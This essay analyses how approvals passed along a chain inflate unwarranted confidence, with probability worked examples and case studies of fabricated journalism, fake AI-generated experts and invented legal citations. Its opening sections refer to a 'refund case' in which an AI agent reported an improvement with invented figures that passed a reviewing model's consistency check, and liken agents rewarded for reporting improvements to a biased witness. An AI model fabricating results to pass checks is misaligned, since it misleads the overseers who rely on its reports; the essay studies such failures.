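Suppose a source is right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, errs equally in both directions, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. After two links, each with a reliability of 0.95, the last report is right about 66 percent of the time. After any number of perfect links, it is still right 70 percent of the time. Locke was therefore right that relaying a report can't make it more reliable than its source, but the loss of strength he described at each remove occurs only if the links garble the report.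 The manager and the analyst in the refund case copied the agent's figure accurately, so it lost almost no reliability before it reached the article. A reader of the article goes wrong only if she thinks that being passed along made the figure more reliable.

### Three approvals and one check

A check can raise the belief a claim deserves above Locke's ceiling, because it can reject false claims more often than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that agents like the one in the refund case are right 70 percent of the time when they report an improvement, and that a check passes 95 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. The check's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often it passes a true claim as a false one, is 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.375.

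The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 70 percent is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Passing one check multiplies the odds by 2.375, which gives about 5.54 to 1, or 85 percent. If a second and third check are independent of the first, each multiplies the odds by 2.375 again. The table follows 1,000 claims through the process.

| Independent checks passed | True claims left | False claims left | Share that are true |
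|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| 1 | 665 | 120 | 85% |
| 2 | 632 | 48 | 93% |
| 3 | 600 | 19 | 97% |

A reader of the analyst's article sees that a reviewing model, a manager and an analyst have all accepted the claim. Only the reviewing model checked it, and the manager and the analyst relayed its verdict. All 785 claims that pass the reviewing model will therefore have three approvals, and 120 of them are false, so the reader should be 85 percent confident in the claim. If she mistakes the approvals for three independent checks, she will be about 97 percent confident. If the reviewing model had also approved whatever it received, all 1,000 claims would have three approvals, and the right level of confidence would be 70 percent.

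The gap between the reader's belief and the right one measures the laundering. It is 12 percentage points with one real check and 27 with none. With one real check, a reader who is 97 percent confident in each of 785 such claims expects about 24 to be false, but 120 are. She has mistakenly treated successive reporters as if they were Hooper's concurrent ones.

When a source is good, the error can look small in percentage points. If the agents were right 95 percent of the time, three imaginary checks would raise the reader's belief to 99.6 percent, less than five points too high. But the checks would still multiply her odds by 13.4 (2.375 cubed), just as they do at 70 percent. The odds factor is a more consistent measure because it depends only on the checks she wrongly assumed.

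The reader often doesn't know whether an approval involved a check. Suppose half of all managers check and the other half sign everything. Together they approve 97.5 percent of true claims and 70 percent of false ones, a ratio of only 1.39. One signature raises her confidence in a claim from 70 to 76 percent, and three from people who decide independently whether to check raise it to 86 percent. She can give an unexplained signature some weight, but much less than she would give a known check.

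All these figures assume that checkers miss errors independently of one another, which is often untrue when the checkers are similar. Failing a real check is also evidence against a claim. In this example, a claim that fails has only a 16 percent chance of being true.

### Claims made to pass

The 40 percent pass rate in the example is an average over false claims, and a fabricator who knows what the checker looks for can pass more often. In the refund case, invented figures only had to be consistent to pass. Suppose fabricated reports pass 95 percent of the time, as true ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and passing the check leaves the reader's belief at 70 percent. Three real, careful checks of this sort would also leave it there. If real experiments produce untidy results and invented ones don't, the ratio can fall below 1, making approval slight evidence against the claim.

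Usually only some false claims are tailored to pass the check. Suppose that of the 300 false claims in the example, 200 are ordinary mistakes that pass 40 percent of the time and 100 are fabrications that pass 95 percent of the time. After three independent checks, about 13 of the mistakes and 86 of the fabrications remain, alongside 600 true claims. The reader should now give a surviving claim an 86 percent chance of being true. Repeating the same kind of check removes most of the honest mistakes, so fabrications grow from a third of the false claims to nearly nine tenths.

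Laplace worked out an early version of this problem. A witness who deceives one time in ten announces that number 79 has come out of an urn of a thousand numbers. If he has no reason to prefer any false number, the announcement is true with probability 9/10, because he would name 79 in only one lie out of 999. If he has bet on 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability drops to 9/120, or 7.5 percent. He lies as often as before, but more of his lies name 79, so his announcement is much weaker evidence. An agent whose developers reward it for reporting improvements is in a similar position when it reports one.

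### Why relaying adds no information

Locke's ceiling has a modern counterpart in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the fact, Y the first report of it and Z a later version that depends on the fact only through Y. Xie, in lecture notes on information theory, gives the result as:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z)

Here I stands for mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The later version can never be more informative about the fact than the first report was, however it is rewritten, summarised or formatted. Suppose again that a yes-or-no source is right 70 percent of the time and that the two answers were equally likely beforehand. Its report carries about 0.12 bits of information about the fact, where 1 bit would settle the question. A relay with a reliability of 0.95 reduces this to about 0.10 bits, and a perfect relay leaves it at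 0.12.

Reviewing a report without its sources can still be useful. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides a planner's risk of error into the lowest risk achievable with the available information and the extra risk from using that information badly. More thought about the same reports can reduce the extra risk, but lowering the achievable minimum requires new access to the sources.

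A reviewing model that notices two contradictory percentages in a report helps a manager who would have missed them. A manager who has read the report as carefully as the model learns nothing new from its verdict, because the contradiction was already in the report. The ratio of 2.375 in the example is the weight a verdict should carry for someone who has seen only the claim, and it would be smaller for someone who had already studied the report.

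The inequality stops applying when a reviewer has evidence about the fact that didn't come through the chain. The reviewer might know from experience that the method can't produce such a large effect, or might look at the original material. In the experiments in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an inspecting agent helped only if it could see the original problem. In the refund case, the crash log was such evidence, so long as the agent couldn't alter it.

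## How invented stories passed editors and fact-checkers

In a newsroom, a reporter vouches for a source, an editor vouches for the reporter, and the publication puts its name to the result. Some magazines also employ fact-checkers, who go through a finished article line by line before publication. When an invented story gets past all these people and is later exposed, the publication sometimes lets someone read its files and question the staff, so outsiders can learn what each person looked at.

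### Janet Cooke and the boy nobody met

On September 28, 1980, *The Washington Post* ran "Jimmy's World," a front-page article by 26-year-old reporter Janet Cooke about an eight-year-old heroin addict in Washington. It won a Pulitzer Prize the following April. Two days after the announcement, Cooke admitted in writing that she had never met such a boy. The paper's ombudsman, an in-house critic on leave from a university job, then interviewed the staff. Cooke declined to see him, so the resulting account, *The Players* (Green, 1981), is her colleagues' version.

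Cooke began with 145 pages of notes and two hours of tape from real interviews with social workers and drug experts. When she mentioned an eight-year-old addict to Milton Coleman, the city editor, he told her it was a front-page story. She failed to find that boy, but a week later she said she had found another.

Coleman had promised Cooke that her sources would stay confidential, and he didn't ask for the mother's name or address. Cooke's draft ran to more than 13 pages, described the boy's shirt and the plastic covers on the sofa, and gave his first name as Tyrone. She also told Coleman which school the boy attended. Coleman checked one part of the story with an outsider, asking someone who knew about heroin whether people inject it the way Cooke described. They do, but Cooke could have learned that from her real interviews, so the answer wasn't evidence that the boy existed.

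After Coleman reviewed the story, the paper's lawyer looked for details that might identify the family and suggested removing some, which made the story harder to check. Bob Woodward, who ran the metropolitan staff, saw no risk of libel because everyone in the story was anonymous. He asked Cooke to tell him about her visit and found her convincing. Ben Bradlee, the executive editor, read the article and admired it. Coleman said afterwards that he had expected "the extra eyes of the backup system" to catch whatever he missed. He thought the other editors had assumed he knew the story was true.

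After the story was published, the police searched for the boy for 17 days. The mayor announced early on that the city knew the boy's identity and was treating him. The mayor was wrong, but his first statement still reassured Bradlee and his deputy, Howard Simons, when city officials later called the story untrue. Woodward was reassured by a letter from a doctor who wrote that large cities are full of Jimmys but didn't claim to have met the boy in the story.

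Several colleagues had doubts. Courtland Milloy, a reporter, drove Cooke through the neighbourhood where she said the boy lived, and she couldn't tell him whether they had passed the house. He told Coleman, who thought he might be jealous. Vivian Aplin-Brownlee, who had been Cooke's editor until then, told Coleman that she had never believed the story, but the two were on poor terms. Cooke's flatmate had looked through the notes and found nothing about the boy, but didn't tell an editor. Because the draft included a first name, a rumour had spread in the newsroom that Coleman knew who the child was. As late as February, editors were telling doubtful reporters that he knew.

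Simons eventually told Coleman to go with Cooke to find the boy. Cooke said she had just been to the house and the family had moved to Baltimore. Coleman was furious and Simons began to have misgivings, but neither pursued the matter. Woodward then backed the story for a Pulitzer. He told Green it would be absurd to recheck stories before nominating them, since the paper had already said they were true. That is a reasonable point about the paper's standards, but it means the nomination added prestige without adding a check. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The fabulist who changed journalism*, the Pulitzer committee moved the story from the local-news category to feature writing so that it would win.

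The prize led to Cooke's exposure. Editors at *The Toledo Blade*, where she had worked before, noticed that her official prize biography didn't match their own information. The Associated Press made inquiries, and Vassar College confirmed that she had attended for one year and never graduated. The *Post* had two conflicting résumés from her, which nobody had compared. That evening, editors read her notes for the first time and found no sign of an interview with a child. Coleman drove her to the street she had named, but she couldn't find the house, and she confessed during the night.

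Bradlee told Green that no system can protect a newspaper from a pathological liar, and that a paper with such a system would never meet a deadline. Green concluded that the system had failed because nobody used it. Green's view fits the facts better, because the editors had more than six months to read the notes and look for the house, and they needed only one evening to do both.

### Stephen Glass and the notes he wrote for checkers

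When the Supreme Court of California denied Stephen Glass a licence to practise law in *In re Glass* (2014), it found that he had fabricated material for more than 40 articles between June 1996 and May 1998, most famously for the political magazine *The New Republic*. The magazine had fact-checkers, but according to the court's description, quoted in Poynter (2014), Glass wrote elaborate reporter's notes that gave them the impression that he had done the background work and that his informants had said the words he attributed to them.

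A checker who compared a quotation in one of Glass's articles with his notes would have found that they matched, because he had invented both. Checking against notes is a sensible way to catch a misheard name or a wrong figure from an honest but sometimes careless writer. It was useless against Glass, since a match was about as likely for an invented quotation as for a real one (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

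Some of Glass's inventions were harder to detect than others. Courthouse News' *Serial Fabulist Steve Glass Spiked From California Bar* mentions a quotation disparaging a congressman, which Glass attributed to an unnamed source whom a checker could hardly have traced. But his article "Hack Heaven" featured a software company, and companies leave records. In May 1998 Adam Penenberg, a reporter at the online edition of *Forbes*, tried to follow up the article and could find no trace of the company. Charles Lane, the editor of *The New Republic*, then investigated and uncovered the deception.

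Glass responded by producing more evidence, including fake business cards, websites and interview notes, according to ABC7's *Stephen Glass, journalist fired for fake stories, denied law license*. His stories had won rave reviews and also raised suspicions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court weighs granting disgraced journalist Stephen Glass law license* (2013). The court in his law license case was judging his character rather than the magazine's editing, so its opinion is better evidence of his methods than of how his editors handled those suspicions.

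The court's ruling led the AP to make a small error, reporting that "Hack Heaven" had appeared in *George* magazine. Elias (2014), in *Correction*, explains that the mistake came from the court. Nobody had invented anything, and a court is about as trustworthy a source as a reporter can find, but checking the original article would have shown where it ran.

### Rolling Stone and a source whom others believed

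In November 2014 *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", in which a student it called Jackie said that seven men had raped her at a University of Virginia fraternity house. The magazine withdrew her account within weeks and later asked Columbia University's journalism school to find out what had gone wrong. The investigators had access to the writer's records and drafts and took no payment beyond expenses, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation*. *Rolling Stone's investigation*, their report in the same journal, found no evidence that the writer, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, had invented facts. After four months, the police found no substantive basis for the account in the article. The false account therefore reached the magazine through Jackie, who declined to answer the investigators' questions.

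Erdely met Jackie through Emily Renda, a university employee who worked on sexual assault issues, and later said that the introduction gave Jackie a "stamp of credibility". Renda had also mentioned the allegations in testimony to a Senate committee, and she told Erdely that the university hoped two more women would come forward about the same fraternity. The magazine's fact-checker had the impression that the university believed the story, but the university had only heard a version of it and had reached no conclusion. Everything anyone knew about the other two women came from Jackie. The employee, the Senate testimony and the university's interest looked like separate support, but all of it rested on Jackie's word. Renda had even cautioned Erdely that Jackie's memory might not be perfect.

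The most important omission was that Erdely never spoke to three friends who had met Jackie on the night in question. The article recounted a callous conversation among them and quoted one, under the name "Randall", scornfully refusing an interview, but all of these words came from Jackie. "Randall" told the investigators that the conversation in which he supposedly refused never took place. All three said they would have talked to Erdely if she had called, and that Jackie had originally named a different man as her date that night.

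Erdely contacted the fraternity, but she asked only for comment on allegations of gang rape and gave no date or details. After the article appeared, the fraternity's local president said that its bank records and social media showed no party on the night of the alleged rape. He also said that none of its members had worked as a lifeguard at the university pool, as the alleged ringleader supposedly had.

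People at the magazine knew about some of these gaps. Erdely noted in bold type in her first draft that the friends' dialogue came entirely from Jackie. The fact-checker marked the quotation from "Randall" and asked whether anyone could confirm it with him. She pressed the point with Erdely and Sean Woods, the editor, who decided that they were comfortable not telling readers that nobody had contacted him. The fact-checker didn't take the issue to the head of her department. Woods also cut a sentence disclosing that Jackie had refused to give the ringleader's full name.

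These edits removed the record of where the claim came from. Unlike anyone who read the draft, the magazine's readers could not see that a scene with four people in it had one source. In WGBH's *Report on Retracted Rolling Stone Rape Story Cites Systematic Failing* (2015), Steve Coll, who led the investigation, said the pseudonyms and attribution also hid that the magazine had never identified or spoken to the friends.

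The checker had worked hard on other parts of the story. She spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, who corrected her on details, and had no doubts afterward. Will Dana, the managing editor, said he had trusted fact-checking to resolve the remaining problems. The head of fact-checking trusted everyone involved and said that editors above her had made the decisions about the three friends.

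A week after publication, Erdely asked Jackie once more for the ringleader's name. Jackie gave one but wasn't sure how to spell it. This alarmed Erdely, who couldn't connect anyone by that name with the account. By then other journalists had publicly questioned the article, and a *Washington Post* reporter was preparing a story based on his own interviews at the university. On December 5 the magazine told readers that it no longer trusted the account. The investigators feared that the article had encouraged the belief that women often invent rape allegations, although studies of crime records have found that 2 to 8 percent of reports are false.

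### Claas Relotius and the colleague who went to Arizona

*Der Spiegel*, a German news magazine, has by far the largest fact-checking department of any publication in the country, with about 50 people. Yet between 2014 and 2018 it published about 60 pieces that Claas Relotius wrote or contributed to, many of them partly or largely invented. He won about 40 prizes. *Der Fall Relotius* (Der Spiegel, 2019) is the report of the three-member commission that investigated the case. The inquiry was only partly external, because two members worked for the magazine and one of them had assisted the editors in the final days before Relotius confessed. Its findings are nonetheless harsh. Relotius declined to talk to the commission.

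Relotius's department specialised in long narrative reporting and had its own checker, who handled stories from anywhere in the world and seldom consulted the specialists. The magazine's rules also required less verification for descriptions of places and people in such articles. Relotius exploited both weaknesses. He would point out a passage he was unsure of, then tell the checker that another needed no checking because he had it from the local police. If something couldn't be verified, he said he had seen it himself or read it in files on the spot. He also tried to keep several articles out of the magazine's English edition, where the Americans he described could have read them.

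But some of his errors were easy to find. In November 2015 a reader checked one article with a simple Google search and emailed a calm, detailed list of mistakes to the editor-in-chief and to Matthias Geyer, the head of the department. Nobody asked the fact-checkers to look into it, and the reader never got an answer.

In 2017 a crew from the magazine's television arm went to Iraq to film a boy from one of Relotius's articles, supposedly one of two brothers whom Islamic State had used for suicide attacks. They found him, but he had a different name, was in a different prison and was probably not the other boy's brother. Relotius came to the editing room and explained the discrepancies away. At his request, the filmmaker changed the boy's name in the film to match the article. The crew didn't investigate further, partly because they assumed that the checkers had verified the article. The name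 change made the film appear to support Relotius, even though the crew had found evidence against him.

Juan Moreno, a freelancer whom the magazine could drop at almost any time, finally exposed Relotius. In November 2018 the two men wrote an article about migrants heading for the United States and an American militia waiting at the border. Moreno reported from Mexico and Relotius supposedly from Arizona. When Moreno saw the page layout, he noticed a problem with the photographs. A man whom Relotius called Chris Jaeger had appeared in *The New York Times* as Chris Maloof.

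Moreno warned the checker, who said that he was responsible only for ordinary verification and otherwise had to believe the author. On November 16 Moreno told Geyer that parts of the article were fake. Geyer, by his account, replied that Moreno was about to execute either a colleague or himself. Two days later Moreno sent his evidence in writing, including Maloof's Instagram profile. The commission thought the editors could have settled the matter then by writing to Maloof. Instead, they gave Moreno's email to Relotius, asked him to respond, and didn't show Moreno the response for three weeks. On November 30 the magazine printed a cover story on climate change with passages by Relotius about the Pacific nation of Kiribati, where he had never been.

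That same day Moreno was in Arizona, collecting evidence at his own expense. On video, a militia member named Tim Foley said he didn't know Relotius. Maloof said the same a few days later and held up his hands, which didn't have the tattoos Relotius had described. When the editors confronted Relotius with the videos, he showed them an email from Foley's wife that he had altered to make it appear to prove he had been there. She had written to complain that he had not.

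Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to become one of the magazine's chief editors, found the email persuasive and told Moreno that he was an interested party. In his defence, Fichtner later said he had to weigh two videos of uncertain origin against a colleague's clean record. Moreno then showed how little such an email proved by having a friend set up an account one digit away from the address of another supposed militiaman and send the newsroom an absurd message confirming everything Relotius had said. On the night of December 12, the editor Özlem Gezer got Relotius to talk. Hours later the magazine opened his work email and discovered the forgery, and he confessed that day.

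### Which explanations fit all the cases

| Case | Origin of the fabrication | Evidence accepted | Missing outside contact | Prestige that raised trust | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke | Reporter | A vivid draft and a convincing retelling | The boy and his mother | Front page, then a Pulitzer | Former employer spotted a false biography |
| Glass | Reporter | Notes he had written himself | People and firms in the articles | Rave reviews | Outside reporter, then his editor |
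| *Rolling Stone* | Source | Her detailed account and other people's belief in it | Three friends and the alleged ringleader | Apparent backing of a university | Other journalists, then the writer |
| Relotius | Reporter | His claimed observations, later a forged email | The people he described | About 40 prizes | Co-author traced two of them |

Confidentiality only partly explains these failures, though editors often blame it. It fits Cooke's case best, but even there Simons told Green that an editor may ask for a source's name and reject the story if the reporter refuses. Woods and Erdely said they had been too deferential to Jackie as a rape survivor. The Columbia investigators thought deference couldn't account for the failure, because Jackie never asked the magazine not to contact the three friends. Confidentiality explains even less in Relotius's case, since the man he presented as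 Jaeger had a public Instagram profile.

Another common explanation is that editors believed what they wanted to hear. Erdely was looking for a single, emblematic case before she spoke to Jackie. Geyer had sent Moreno and Relotius a description of the characters he wanted, including a border guardian who had voted for Trump. Aplin-Brownlee said that Coleman believed Cooke's story because he wanted to. There is less evidence about what Glass's editors wanted. But editors also commission and print many true stories they had hoped to find. Showing that editors scrutinize welcome stories less would require comparing how the same editors treated unwelcome ones, and none of these investigations made that comparison.

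In all these cases, people trusted whoever came immediately before them in the chain, or assumed that somebody else was doing the checking. The German Times reports that prize jurors who had honoured Relotius were ashamed, but pointed out that checking the facts was *Der Spiegel*'s job. Deference to stars fits only some of the cases. It fits Relotius, whom one colleague called the talent of a century, and probably Glass. It doesn't fit Cooke, who had been at the paper for nine months, working on a weekly local section, and became a star because of the invented story. At *Rolling Stone*, Woods trusted Erdely's judgment after years of working with her, but the fabrication came from a student he had never dealt with.

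The best explanation is that editors and fact-checkers checked whether a story was consistent instead of whether the people and events in it existed. Coleman confirmed how heroin users inject, Glass's checkers had his notes, and the checker at *Rolling Stone* went over Jackie's account with Jackie. Some of this checking took a lot of work, which may have made it more reassuring. But the explanation is partly true by definition. If someone had insisted on finding Jimmy, the story would never have run, so any invented person who reaches print is one whose existence nobody properly checked.

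It also leaves out the people who noticed. The checker at *Rolling Stone* asked for the right contact, and Moreno told his editors whom to call, but neither had the authority to make anyone act. Coleman and Woodward attributed doubts about Cooke to jealousy, and the editors at *Der Spiegel* treated Moreno's evidence as a quarrel between colleagues. A jealous colleague can still be right, and an editor in either newsroom could have checked whether the doubts were justified without judging the colleague's motives.

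### What exposed hoaxes leave out

Researchers can study only exposed hoaxes. These cases show how an oversight chain can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many invented stories editors stopped before publication or how many remain undetected in the archives. Such cases could occur even if fact-checkers caught 99 of every 100 invented stories.

The commission at *Der Spiegel* acknowledged part of this problem. It found no second case like Relotius's, but warned that this didn't rule out other forgeries. It did find two heavily falsified articles by another writer, who had contributed 43 pieces to the magazine and its website. It re-examined his work because the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* newspaper's magazine had caught him with an invented story in January 2019, before printing it. Without that discovery, the two articles might have gone undetected. A better estimate of how common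 forgeries are would require rechecking a random sample of published articles against their original sources.

Selection also distorts the comparison between the cases. Cooke's prize also exposed her, even though the table seems to show that prizes protect fabricators. Editors in Toledo read her biography only because she had won. A duller invention that won nothing would have attracted fewer sceptical readers, so prizewinners may be common among exposed hoaxes partly because they are easier to expose.

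Exposed hoaxes probably also make checking with outside contacts look more effective than it would be against fabrications in general. In every case here, a phone call to an outside contact would have settled the matter, but hoaxes come to light through such contacts. When a writer invents a remark by an unnamed source, as Glass did against the congressman, a fact-checker has nobody to call.

Only some exposed hoaxes get a thorough investigation. In the Organization of News Ombudsmen's *The Relotius Scandal*, a member of the commission recalls that *Der Spiegel* had a new editor-in-chief who hadn't yet taken office when the scandal broke. Because the scandal was his predecessors', it was easier for him to choose openness. Publications whose current leaders would take the blame have less reason to open their files.

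In hindsight, the ignored warnings look more conclusive than they were, because nobody counted the doubts that colleagues raised about true stories. Suppose that 5 stories in 1,000 are inventions, and that colleagues doubt 4 of those 5 but also 1 in 20 of the true ones. The editor then receives about 54 warnings, of which about 50 concern true stories. If she dismisses them all as jealousy, she will be right about the story more than nine times in ten but will still print all five inventions.

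## Fabrications that arrive through freelancers, syndicators and invented experts

Editors at *The Washington Post* and *Der Spiegel* could question a suspected reporter in person and inspect the reporter's notes. But much of what a publication prints comes from people its editors have never met. Freelancers sell single articles, syndicators sell the same material to many newspapers, and outside experts email quotations. Editors have to rely on what other institutions seem to have learned about these people, and in several cases from 2025 and 2026, those institutions had learned very little.

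### Bylines as references

In late September 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto online magazine *The Local*, asked freelancers for story ideas about the privatisation of health care. A writer using the name Victoria Goldiee proposed an article on clinics that charge membership fees. She said she had already interviewed several people, including a Toronto doctor, Danielle Martin, and had written for three Canadian publications. Hune-Brown searched for her name and found articles in *The Guardian*, *The Cut*, *Architectural Digest* and *Dwell*. He and his colleagues decided to give her the assignment.

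He looked more closely only then. He could find none of the Canadian articles, and Martin had never heard of her. He wrote to people whom Goldiee had quoted elsewhere. A law professor quoted in her September article for the *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland* said they had never spoken, and designers quoted in an October article for *Dwell* said the same. When he mentioned the professor's denial on the phone, Goldiee hung up. Several publications then removed her work, and the law journal's editor, Joshua King, apologised to readers for quotations he now believed were fabricated.

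King or the editors at *Dwell* could have discovered this by emailing one or two of the people quoted. King explained that the quotations "raised no red flags" because they were what he would have expected those people to say. The professor said that her supposed remark was "the sort of thing I might say". Anyone inventing a quotation for a real expert will try to make it sound like that expert, so plausibility is weak evidence that a quotation is real. Asking the expert doesn't always settle the question either. Sally Augustin, whom the *Dwell* article quoted, didn't remember an interview and found no trace of one in her inbox, but she couldn't be sure there hadn't been one, and she was happy with the words.

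Goldiee's bylines served as references from editors who had apparently worked with her. Some of the work may have been sound, since a publicist confirmed that a writer of that name had interviewed an actor for *Vogue Philippines*. But a byline shows only that an editor once accepted something, and a portfolio leaves out the refusals. If each editor independently has a 95 percent chance of turning down a fabricated pitch, a writer who tries 60 editors still has a 95 percent chance that at least one will accept.

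Doubts about Goldiee spread less widely than her articles. The lifestyle site PS had removed two of her pieces. Nancy Einhart, a former editor, remembered them as borrowing far too heavily from other publications, but PS publicly said only that they did not meet its editorial standards. Einhart told Hune-Brown that he was the third editor in a couple of months to ask her about Goldiee. The other two had asked privately, so nobody else could learn of their concerns.

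### A supplier's name in place of a check

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed "Heat Index", a 64-page summer guide that recommended 15 books. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes an apology in which Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the paper's owner, said ten of the titles were false. The guide attributed them to real authors, including Isabel Allende, who never wrote the recommended novel *Tidewater*. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had published the same guide three days earlier.

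A freelancer wrote the summer guide for King Features, a syndicator owned by the publisher Hearst. In *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, he told 404 Media that he had generated part of it with AI and missed the errors. King Features forbids its writers to create content with AI and said he had not disclosed that he did. The newspaper's circulation department had bought the guide to save money. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes a spokesman for the newspaper's owner, who said the company had not reviewed the guide or earlier inserts from King Features. He said the company had wrongly assumed that "there would be an editorial process" because the supplier was a newspaper publisher.

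Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* describes that assumption as fairly reasonable, given the supplier's size and experience. The *Inquirer* had an even longer record to go on, having used King Features for comics, puzzles and other material for more than 40 years (Fortune, 2025). But a good record with comics and puzzles is weak evidence that a supplier checks facts.

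The freelancer was in the best position to prevent the error, because he alone knew how he had made the list. Anyone else in the chain could still have found the error by looking up the books. A book blogger did the day after the guide appeared in Chicago. The guide never went through the *Sun-Times* newsroom, so the paper's recent 20 percent cut in editorial staff (Axios, *Sun-Times fallout*, 2025) explains little about the error. The supplier's ban on AI didn't prevent it. The *Sun-Times* now plans to have its editors review licensed material before it runs, which would catch a false title whether or not the writer admits to using AI.

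### Quotations that become credentials

"Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within a few months. *Forbes* quoted her on home offices, *Vice* on wall colours for anxious dogs and the parenting site Netmums on colours for a nursery. In September 2026, Waugh reported in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that Qwoted, a service through which journalists find experts, had removed her because her details were false. He found no sign of her practice online. All her social media profiles led back to Davincified, a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits and presents her as its expert in residence. She did not answer requests to verify her identity.

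A journalist who looked her up would have found well-known outlets treating her as an expert, and could easily have assumed that one of them had confirmed her qualifications. Judging by their web addresses, the Yahoo article that quoted her was a copy of one from *Tom's Guide*, so a single interview looked like two independent appearances.

Davincified was the obvious place to ask who she was, but the retailer gained publicity each time a journalist quoted its expert. Qwoted could have asked for a licence or a reference from a former employer before it offered her to journalists. The journalists had little reason to spend an hour checking a trivial remark about wall paint, but such quotations added up to a reputation that she could use on serious subjects. One psychology website described how she had helped someone "finally feel their grief".

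Harrison Dupré (2026) found in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* that a public relations agency had pitched stories to journalists through invented representatives. In *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*, Waugh (2026) questioned the identities of four finance writers with articles in *Forbes*, *Entrepreneur* and elsewhere. None of the publications he asked could verify them. Real people may still be behind the names, but publications ran their work without keeping any record of who they were.

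### Buying a trusted title

A company can also acquire a reputation by buying the publication that earned it. *Space Daily* had covered space for more than three decades when Brown Brothers Media bought it. Its listed authors later included "Dr. Katherine Chen" and "Dr. James Whitfield", supposedly a former engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and a researcher at the European Space Agency. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reports that neither exists. The European Space Agency said it had no record of Whitfield working there. Brown Brothers Media admitted that before May 2026 its publications had used bylines that did not identify real people, some with false credentials.

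In this case, the company already knew the authors were fake because it had invented them. Anyone who wanted to cite Whitfield could have asked the space agency about him, as Tangermann did. But the site's age made that seem unnecessary, even though the people who had built its record no longer ran it. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that *Space Daily* drew an estimated ten million page views a month, and that the owners put the total for all their sites at 50 million. The company stopped publishing less than two weeks after that investigation appeared, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026).

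### Five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of reality, came out in May 2026 with more than 400 citations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that 26 of its quotations later failed to hold up. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements.

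Rosenbaum says that the editors and proofreaders challenged citations, and that obvious errors such as dead links and false reference numbers were easy to catch. The quotations that got past them read well. Five days after publication, Ben Mullin, a reporter at *The New York Times*, asked for the source of a remark attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later, the newspaper ran a front-page story about the book's invented quotations. Another was a remark that the journalist Kara Swisher had never made, and Rosenbaum texted her to confirm the correct words for the new edition.

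Rosenbaum could have sent that text before publication, and he accepts that he should have caught the errors. He also argues that traditional fact-checking couldn't cope with AI's believable fictions. That argument partly defends his own conduct, and his story is evidence against it, since asking for the source of a quotation is a very old check and it worked at once. A newer problem is that, according to Rosenbaum, AI "fixed" some quotations during editing, so a quotation that was accurate in an early draft could be wrong in a later one. An editor who had checked the early draft would have had no reason to check the quotation again unless the tracked changes showed the alteration.

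### A judge's order

A trial court lent its authority to fabricated citations in *Shahid v. Esaam*, which the Court of Appeals of Georgia decided in 2025. Sufyan Esaam had obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife, Nimat Shahid, only by published notice. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas and that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, replied with seven case citations, none of which appears to exist. Two of them then appeared in the trial court's order rejecting Shahid's request. The order "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch, and American judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side.

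The judge could have looked up both cases in a few minutes. The appeals court made no finding about how they got into the order, so we can only infer why nobody checked them. A judge may expect lawyers to verify their own citations and the other side to object to false ones. The opinion quotes an earlier federal ruling that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role", but in this case a lawyer had supplied the false citations.

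Esaam argued that the trial court's factual findings were beyond review because the record contained no transcript of the hearing. Appeals courts normally presume that a trial court followed the law, but Shahid's appeal pointed out that the two cases did not exist, and the appeals court held that this was enough to overcome the presumption. Lynch's brief had ignored the point and offered 15 more citations, seven of them to non-existent cases and four to real cases with no bearing on the argument. The court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could.

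Shahid had an advantage over the colleagues who doubted Cooke and Relotius. She had a strong motive to check the citations, she could check them in public law reports, and a higher court had to answer her. None of this would have helped if she could not have afforded an appeal.

### What cheap text changes

It is tempting to blame AI for all these fabrications, but the evidence that AI produced them varies a great deal.

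| Case | What is known to be false | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| *Sun-Times* reading list | Ten of 15 titles | The writer admitted it |
| Rosenbaum's book | 26 faulty quotations | The author says he used AI and that it changed some quotations |
| *Space Daily* | Authors and their credentials | Futurism reports it; the owner's quoted admission covers only the bylines and biographies |
| Eleni Nicolaou | Details on Qwoted | Press Gazette's analysis of her photograph and output suggests it |
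| Victoria Goldiee | Interviews that the supposed subjects deny | Hune-Brown suspects it from the style |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* | Case citations | The court suspects it but "can only speculate" |

People could have produced any of these fabrications without AI, as Stephen Glass produced his. AI mainly makes them faster to produce. Inventing a detailed proposal for each of 60 editors used to take weeks and now takes an afternoon.

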